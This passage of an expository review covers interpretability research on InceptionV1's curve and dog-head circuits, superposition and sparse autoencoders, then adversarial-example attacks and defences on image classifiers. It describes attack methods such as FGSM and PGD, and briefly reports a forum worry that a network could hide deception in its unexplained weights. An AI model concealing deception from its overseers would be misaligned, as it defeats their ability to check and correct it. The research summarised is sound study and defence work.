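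Olah and colleagues interpreted such grids as a search for "tangent curves", in which smaller curves excite the later neuron when they lie along a large curve. Other grids fit this interpretation. Early detectors for the opposite curve, a bowl instead of an arch, have negative weights along the same path. An early detector tilted slightly to one side often has its largest weights on the side of the large curve that it matches best. The team also found that the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later detector. Because of this property, which they called equivariance, explaining one detector largely explains the others.

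The grids that the team displayed are not stored in the network in that form, because a 1×1 convolution compresses the input to 32 channels before the 5×5 filters apply. The displayed weight at grid position *p* is a sum over the 32 intermediate channels *k*,

W(p) = Σₖ vₖ(p) uₖ,

where *uₖ* is the weight from the early detector to channel *k*, and *vₖ*(p) is the weight from channel *k* to the later detector. This would be exact if nothing happened between the two steps, but the network applies a ReLU there, and the team acknowledged that their picture ignores it.

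A curve detector has 6,400 incoming weights in the multiplied-out form, including a long tail of small ones, and the team said they did not understand the role of many of these. If 6,000 of them were 0.001 each, and all their inputs had an activity of 1, together they would contribute as much as six weights of 1. In practice their signs probably differ and many cancel, but nobody can establish that by looking only at the large weights.

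In an online discussion of the essay by Olah and colleagues, one commenter worried that researchers would learn to give convincing explanations of 95% of a network's weights while missing something dangerous, such as deception, in the other 5%. Another participant proposed rewriting the understood 95% as an independent program and measuring how much performance drops. A large drop would show that the explanation had missed something important. A third expected dangerous behavior to end up in the unexplained part only if the network were actively obscuring it, but someone replied that an important computation might just be hard to unravel.

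### A replacement written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built what they called an "artificial artificial neural network" to detect curves. They used a small Python program to set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, rather than copying them from InceptionV1. The program followed their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, in which simple edge filters combine into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into full curve detectors.

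They then showed both networks drawings of curves with varying radii and orientations, and measured how strongly each curve detector responded. The responses of the hand-written neurons approximated those of the trained neurons across the range. The hand-written network has around 50,000 weights, so this was a substantial test of whether the researchers had understood the procedure.

The hand-written detectors cope less well with color and texture than the original neurons, which are largely indifferent to both. *Image Model Interpretability* still lists as open problems how well a person can hand-code curve detectors and whether the code can include color. The comparison also covers only the curve neurons. As *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* points out, the curve circuit is not end-to-end, because its output is a neuron and not a label. The experiment therefore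 shows that the team's procedure is enough to detect drawn curves, but not what InceptionV1 would lose if the procedure replaced its own neurons.

Later researchers measured such losses by removing connections or features, called pruning, and checking what still worked. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracted a circuit for each category and scored how well it could replace the network's original output unit. The median circuit needed 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. With 13.3% left, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspected that the complete network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the conflict. A circuit that scores nearly twice as high as the network is not a faithful copy of it, so a high score does not prove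 that the pruned connections were unimportant.

Conversely, a small set of features outside a circuit can be essential to the model's output. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested a circuit extracted from a transformer, a newer architecture than the convolutional network, by disabling every feature outside it. The circuit alone recovered hardly any of the model's original output, and did about as well as a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features returned the output to 0.50 of its original level, and restoring 4% returned it to 0.98.

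Olah and colleagues accepted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about a whole model, but hoped that researchers could eventually use the narrower claims to build the broader ones. A commenter on the essay doubted this, citing Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A cell's next state is easy to predict from its neighbors, but predicting the grid a million steps later may be impossible without running the whole simulation. Another commenter replied that trained networks differ because they learn from the real world, which has recurring structure such as trees and cars. That is a reason to expect a network to have understandable parts, but it doesn't guarantee that understanding them will explain the whole network.

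### Dog heads that face left and right

The dog-head circuit, which spans four layers, comes closer to the behavior of the whole classifier. For three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right, and units in each pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. The pathways then feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases".

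A simplified version needs two inputs, *l* for evidence of a left-facing head and *r* for evidence of a right-facing one. Each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, and the last neuron adds the results:

head = max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l)

The output is 1 if one of *l* and *r* is 1 and the other is 0, and it is 0 if both are 1. The circuit thus resembles the logical operation XOR, though the real one is less strict because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later neurons through more direct connections.

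The weights show that the network takes account of how eyes, fur and snout are arranged, though it could have simply responded to any jumble of them. For example, a unit for a head with a neck receives excitation from a head detector only on the side where the head should be. The team was surprised that gradient descent had found this solution.

Editing the circuit tests the explanation. If the pathways work as described, removing a right-facing unit should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face right. Olah reported that when the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified right-facing animals. This is better evidence than the shape of the weights alone, because it connects the circuit to the labels the network produces.

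### Neurons with several meanings

Explanations like these assume that each neuron has one meaning. Neuron 4e:55, in a later module of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualizations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct images, which was evidence against the three sharing some subtle property, such as a shiny, rounded shape. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to the circuits program.

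The difficulty multiplies with each connected neuron. Suppose neurons A and B are connected, and each responds to five unrelated things. If each responded to only one, the weight between them would represent a single relationship, such as "a wheel is evidence for a car". With five each, 5 × 5 = 25 possible relationships share that weight. The weight may be positive because wheels are evidence for cars, while its effect on the other 24 pairs is an accident that the network corrects elsewhere. Adding a third neuron that responds to five things brings the number of paths to 125.

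A feature that responds to unrelated things can sometimes be separated into distinct subcircuits. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) studied a feature that responds to both dogs and metal cylinders. The paper identified the connections needed to preserve each response and obtained two separable subcircuits. As a control, it divided the same pictures into two random halves. The resulting subcircuits largely coincided, as expected if the earlier separation came from the difference between dogs and cylinders. The method requires someone to notice both meanings first and sort the images by meaning.

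The team drew their explanation for polysemantic neurons from their third example. In mixed4c, a module in the middle-to-late part of the network, a single neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The next module spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than forming another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The order was important to them because the network had a clean car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others. Without that neuron, the mixture might have meant only that the network could not easily distinguish cars from dogs.

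They believed that mixing saves neurons, and an invented example shows how it could. Suppose one neuron responds to terriers and another to spaniels, each with an activity of 1, and that a car excites both by 0.7. A later neuron can recover the car by computing

car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1).

A terrier or a spaniel alone gives 0, and a car gives 0.4, so two neurons now carry three features. However, a terrier and a spaniel together give 1, which wrongly indicates a car. This arrangement works well only if the features that share neurons rarely occur together, as is plausible for cars and dogs. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles, so a large layer could represent far more features than it has neurons.

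The weights show that the car feature is spread across neurons, but the idea that the network does this to save neurons is an inference from one circuit. One of the people who drew that inference has since changed his mind.

### The same features in other networks

The practical value of the work depends most on universality. If every network learned different features, researchers would have to start again with each new model. Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers would then have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models did not change every year. If universality held in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

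The team had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Other groups had already shown that separately trained networks develop correlated neurons, but correlated neurons may detect different things. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would be correlated because dogs have fur. To prove that different networks learn the same features and circuits, the team would have needed to match features over several layers in several networks and then find the same weights between them, which they had not done.

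*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested single units of an image classifier the way physiologists test animal neurons. Many units were selective for the curvature of boundaries, with selectivity approaching that of exemplary neurons in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. This gives the curve work some independent support from neuroscience, but like that work, it concerns a fairly simple feature.

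Olah noted, however, that some reinforcement learning models trained on Atari games seemed to learn few meaningful features, and he listed the reason as an open question. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim about networks in general. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* distinguishes two versions of universality. The modest version is that similar models trained on similar data tend to reach similar solutions. The bolder version, which it considers probably false, is that a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of learning.

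Residual networks prompted another objection in the forum discussion. A layer in such a network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

output = x + f(x)

With a hundred or more layers, each correction can be small. One commenter thought the success of these networks was evidence against the claims in *Zoom In*, because it suggested a continuous "massaging" of the data instead of a series of steps that people could follow. The curve detectors in ResNetV2-50 show that a residual network can contain recognizable features, but they don't show that its deeper layers compute in readable steps. *Image Model Interpretability* includes among its unsolved problems how well circuits techniques can reverse engineer a residual network. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) addresses part of this problem by studying how one such network computes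 a response that does not depend on an object's size.

### Later examinations of InceptionV1

By 2024 researchers had a tool for looking for features that no single neuron represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a sum of a few active features out of many:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ*(x) is its strength on this input, and *b* is a constant. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the tool to the network's five early layers. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are, and had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons. To avoid judging a feature only by the photographs that activate it most strongly, Gorton sampled photographs from ten evenly spaced levels of activation.

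The results corrected *Zoom In*, which had described the curve family as covering every orientation. The ten neurons leave gaps. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of drawn curves and found detectors for several of the missing orientations. These had gone unnoticed because each is a combination of neurons, which a researcher cannot find by examining one neuron at a time.

Neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, was another candidate for superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the number of active features. As the penalty increased, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This supports the view that the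 neuron combines two separate curve detectors. It also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton called the study a very early report and did not try to show that its examples were typical. The study also trained on a single branch, which assumes that each feature stays within one branch. A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that this assumption was wrong, because many features were spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve features remain valid, but the study must have missed features that cross between branches.

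Gorton's findings fit the superposition account. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had led the curve work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this account was wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata says that the famous early examples, including the neuron for cats and cars, had misled the field, "including me". On the new view, most of these mixtures follow a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. Cammarata also blames flaws in the architecture, which made the mixing worse by causing the later layers to "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look more confused than it was.

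The main evidence comes from the network's last layer, where the original team had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after architectural changes of the kind designers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same. This result is a serious problem for the original explanation that a shortage of neurons forced the late layers to mix unrelated features. If that were true, changes that added no neurons should not have removed the mixtures.

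Cammarata's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the tests on people by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found that none of the newer and larger vision models they examined was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Their participants had to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit, whereas Cammarata judged whether a neuron's role made sense. Cammarata's essay is also informal and presents its conclusion as a working hypothesis. A controlled test of the altered network with outside judges would help settle the matter. Researchers are having a similar argument about language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, while inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment.

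Cammarata's result about the last layer also has little bearing on Gorton's curve detectors. They come from an early layer, which the original team already understood well, and the missing orientations are present there whether or not later layers have more features than neurons. Superposition could occur among the curve detectors of mixed3b and still be a poor explanation for a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

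## Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

The gradient ascent that produces a feature visualization can also make a network fail. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013, looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network give an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they minimized

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

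while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The loss is small when the network favors the wrong label, and they tuned the number *c* to find a change that was as small as possible but still worked.

Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

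Szegedy and colleagues were more surprised that adversarial examples transferred between networks. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, although stronger random noise never fooled the smaller one. Some examples transferred to networks trained on different images, so the peculiarities of one training run could not fully explain them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" among possible images that random sampling would almost never hit.

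### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered a simpler account and a much faster attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy began with a linear score, w · x. If an attacker adds a change η, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most if every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its own weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative:

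η = ε sign(w)

The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*. For 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the rise is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If a positive score means "cat", a score of −0.5 becomes 0.5 and the label changes to "cat", although no input moved by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and InceptionV1 has 150,528.

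Near a given image, the gradient ∇ₓL of a deep network's loss *L* plays the role of the weights, as the gradient of a class score does in a saliency map. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *y* for the correct label. The attack needs only one backpropagation pass. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store, it made GoogLeNet classify an image of a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

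Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then added such examples to the training data, generating new ones as the weights changed. The network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits fell slightly too. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, which fits the linear account, since random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. When the network trained on adversarial examples misclassified an attacked digit, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

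### Norm limits and projected gradient descent

Whether a network resists attack depends on what the attacker may do, which researchers specify in a threat model. The most common one in this literature limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change δ to the image, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no pixel value moves by more than ε. A limit on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, instead allows a large change to a few pixels if the others stay nearly the same. Researchers also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most query the network or attack a substitute and hope the same images fool the original.

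Norm limits are a rough way to require that changes to an image be too small to notice. They make results comparable, but they exclude attacks that rotate the image or put a sticker on the object.

Within such a limit, one large step along the gradient is often a poor attack, because the loss may curve before the step ends. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

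xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8, four upward steps of 2 take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker with more time can repeat it from several such points.

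PGD can still miss the image with the highest loss, since the loss may have many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks, but of nearly the same height. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks do not find.

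### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training chooses weights that minimize the average loss. Mądry and colleagues wanted weights that minimize the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the limit:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization is the defender's. If the inner maximum is small for an image, then by definition no permitted change fools the network on it. In practice, training approximates the maximum with PGD. One training step on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, goes as follows:

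1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within 8 units per pixel, on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2 to raise the loss on each image.
3. Keep the correct labels and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the altered images.

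A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin justifies the third operation. Under certain conditions, the gradient at the attacker's best image is also the right gradient for the defender. Neural networks with ReLUs do not meet these conditions exactly, and PGD finds the best image only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The main drawback is the extra computation, since seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight times as much work as an ordinary training step.

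Mądry and colleagues tested the resulting CIFAR-10 network with attacks of different strengths, all with the same limit of 8.

| Test of the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| Examples transferred from an ordinary network (PGD) | 86.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so the defense lowered accuracy on those images by about eight percentage points. But the defended network classified almost half of the attacked images correctly, while an ordinary network gets nearly all of them wrong. The defense worked much better on MNIST, where accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one, with attacks allowed to change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

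Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A small network that ordinary training could make accurate sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explained that a robust classifier has to separate boxes around the data points rather than just the points themselves, and the boundary between boxes can be far more complicated. The attack used in training also mattered. When they trained with the fast gradient sign method and a large limit on the perturbation, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples that attack produced but had no resistance to PGD.

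Robust accuracy is measured under a particular attack, so it is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. In the table, going from one step to 20 lowered it by more than ten points, and a better attack that nobody has thought of might lower it further.

### Nine defenses under attack

By early 2018 many researchers were reporting defenses that seemed to stop PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks by Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely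 and the other partially, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

Thermometer encoding is a clear case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linear behavior that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. But the encoding jumps between levels, so its gradient is zero or undefined and PGD cannot use it. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally in the forward pass and replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, their attack reduced the accuracy of the encoding alone from an apparent 50% to zero. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 80% to 30%, worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

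Another defense randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. Its designers had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random transformations at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third kind of defense ran the image through a long repair process before classification, which made gradients vanish or explode. For one such defense, PixelDefend, using a smooth approximation again worked, and accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

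Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces each input with the nearest image that a second network can generate, and the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. One of the six papers whose methods failed completely had proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its authors said they had not meant as a defense.

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for theirs on CIFAR-10. The other defence trained on adversarial examples made for an earlier network, and its claimed accuracy was much lower.

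They concluded from this experience that later defenses should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker must be able to adapt the attack to the new version. They compared the final attack to a final evaluation on test data, which loses its value if the designer keeps adjusting the model afterward.

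They also listed warning signs of a flawed evaluation. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, because it can replace the image entirely. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist, and the reported robustness is unreliable. Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in its inventors' results, where transferred examples reduced accuracy more than their white-box attack did.

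A defender has a heavier burden of proof than an attacker, because the defender has to argue that no attack works, and a single successful attack would disprove that. Even if a good adaptive attack fails, that is limited evidence that the defence is robust, because a more inventive attacker may still succeed.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within the threat model, including attacks not yet invented. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents one for networks with a single hidden layer.

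The proof concerns the margin *f*(x), the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. An attack succeeds if it makes the margin positive. For a linear classifier the largest possible margin is easy to compute:

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

In the example with 1,000 inputs, the second term is 1.0, so the attacker can raise the margin by at most 1.0. An image with a margin of −1.5 is therefore safe, because its margin can reach only −0.5, but an image with a margin of −0.8 is not, because its margin can reach 0.2.

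A hidden layer complicates the calculation because the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off. With hidden weights *W* and output weights *v*, the rate at which the margin changes with pixel *i* is

Σₖ vₖ sₖ Wₖᵢ,

where *sₖ* is 1 if hidden unit *k* is on and 0 if it is off. Raghunathan and colleagues looked for the settings of all the *sₖ* that make the gradient as large as possible, whether or not any nearby image produces those settings. With 500 hidden units there are 2⁵⁰⁰ on-off combinations, too many to try. They replaced the search with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its answer is never smaller than the true maximum, so a certificate based on it is valid, but the answer may be much larger, and then the certificate fails for images that are in fact safe.

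The bound is differentiable, so training can lower it together with the ordinary loss. On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test digits and proved that no attack within that limit could raise the error above 35%. PGD raised it to about 16%, so the true worst-case error lies between about 16% and 35%.

The guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a slight rotation of a digit can change some pixels by more than that. The method also handled only a shallow network on an easy dataset, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on unmodified images. Training had to compute the leading eigenvectors of large matrices at every step. For networks trained in other ways, the certificate took about eight hours to compute and was usually too loose to be useful. One adversarially trained network resisted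 PGD well, but the bound did not prove that it was robust.

Other certificates soon relaxed some of these restrictions. At about the same time, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a method that used linear programs and worked on deeper networks, including a four-layer one with a provable error of at most 5.7% on MNIST. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter bound for ReLU networks of any depth. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without that bound. Certificates ended the contest between attackers and defenders for the networks they covered, but those networks were far smaller than InceptionV1.

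### Linearity and high dimensions

Researchers could measure and reduce the vulnerability without agreeing on its cause. The linear account predicts that adversarial examples lie along broad directions rather than in the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this by moving a digit steadily along the sign of the gradient, and found that once the wrong label appeared, it persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes (ε). The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, if separately trained networks learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for the deep network and a network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points and so behave much less linearly.

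That is good evidence that linearity contributes, but linearity cannot be the whole explanation. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues also consist of linear operations and ReLUs, yet they are much harder to fool, so what a network learns must matter as well as the form of its calculations.

High-dimensional geometry could produce adversarial examples even when the classes are perfectly distinct. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed the spheres in many directions, so it misclassified some points on each sphere. An optimizer finds these points easily, though random sampling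 almost never does. The example is artificial, but it proves that a classifier can have near-perfect average accuracy and still misclassify points close to most inputs.

### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people do not notice. On this account, training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change to the image.

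They defined a feature as a function *f* that gives each image a number. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has an average agreement of 1.0 and an attacker can lower it to 0.9. The shape is still useful under attack. If a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using the texture.

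The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network called it a cat. They labeled the altered image "cat", then altered and relabeled the rest of the training set in the same way. To a person, every image looks mislabeled. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

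| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most informative because a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a cat", makes the visible evidence misleading. A network that learned to label visible dogs as cats would get the test photographs of dogs wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned cat-related patterns from the small changes.

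Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the fragile features from the training images. They started each new image from an unrelated one and adjusted it until its activations in the last hidden layer of a robust network matched those of an original training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images was considerably more robust than one trained on the originals, so vulnerability depends partly on the training data.

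The account poses a problem for the interpretability work described earlier. Feature visualization suppresses high-frequency patterns so that people can recognize the result. If the network relies on some of those patterns, suppressing them makes the picture less faithful to the network. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that researchers must change how they train networks to get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people.

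### Replies to the relabeling experiment

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether some robust features had leaked into the altered images. A linear model that used only provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the set with random labels, so leakage explains part of that set's result. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the evidence from the fixed rule was stronger and that most of the accuracy from that set plausibly came from non-robust features.

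Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace briefly trained a network, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained only on those unaltered images, with the first network's wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace interpreted both experiments as distillation, in which one network learns another's behavior from its outputs, even when those outputs are wrong.

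*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) made the most direct challenge. Nakkiran designed an attack to push one network toward a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with these examples, the new network learned the visible, misleading association and scored 2.5% on the real test set. An attacker can therefore deliberately find adversarial examples that contain no useful features.

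Nakkiran also built a dataset that seems to have no fragile features. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it fit even the wrong labels changed its answer after a change of 0.01. The network was robust if training stopped early, so the cause was overfitting, a fault in learning.

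In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that bugs also cause adversarial examples and said they had never meant to deny it. They maintained only that fixing bugs will not be enough. They also used Nakkiran's result against Wallace's interpretation. Both their images and Nakkiran's carry the labels that the attacked network gives them, so if distillation fully explained the results, both sets should teach a new network equally well. In fact, only the set whose examples transfer teaches it well. This strong reply ties transfer to useful features more closely than the first paper did.

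*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later disputed whether the fragile patterns should be called features. Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from models trained on labels and tested them on more models of the same kind. The patterns were much less useful to models that learn by other methods, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. On this evidence, they look more like shortcuts for one style of training than general properties of cats and dogs. The relabeling result still stands for the classifiers that safety researchers studied, all of which learned from labels.

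### Interference between features

Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, may be a more mechanical cause. Features that share neurons interfere slightly with one another. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 1,000 others, and pushing any one of them by 0.02 moves the cat feature by 5% of that amount. An attacker who pushes all of them in the right directions moves it by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0, even if each push is too small to notice. The sum has the same form as the linear example, with overlaps in place of weights.

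In 2025 Owen Lewis and Gorton, who had found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in those networks and in the image classifier ResNet18. The evidence from the small networks is stronger because the researchers controlled superposition directly. Adversarial training changes many things about a real classifier at once, so superposition might fall as robustness rises without causing the rise.

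The superposition account also has to explain why a new network can learn about ordinary photographs from adversarial changes. It could if separately trained networks pack the same features together in similar ways, since an example that exploits one network's overlaps would then exploit another's too. If Cammarata is right that superposition was a poor explanation for mixed neurons in InceptionV1, it may also be a poor explanation for that network's adversarial examples.

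These explanations are largely compatible. Linearity explains how small changes add up, many of those changes contain fragile features, and overfitting and interference are further sources of sensitivity. But the explanations imply different remedies. Reducing overfitting would help if bugs were the main problem, but if networks fail because they use patterns that do predict labels, designers have to stop them from using those patterns and accept some loss of accuracy.

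### Robust accuracy after 2017

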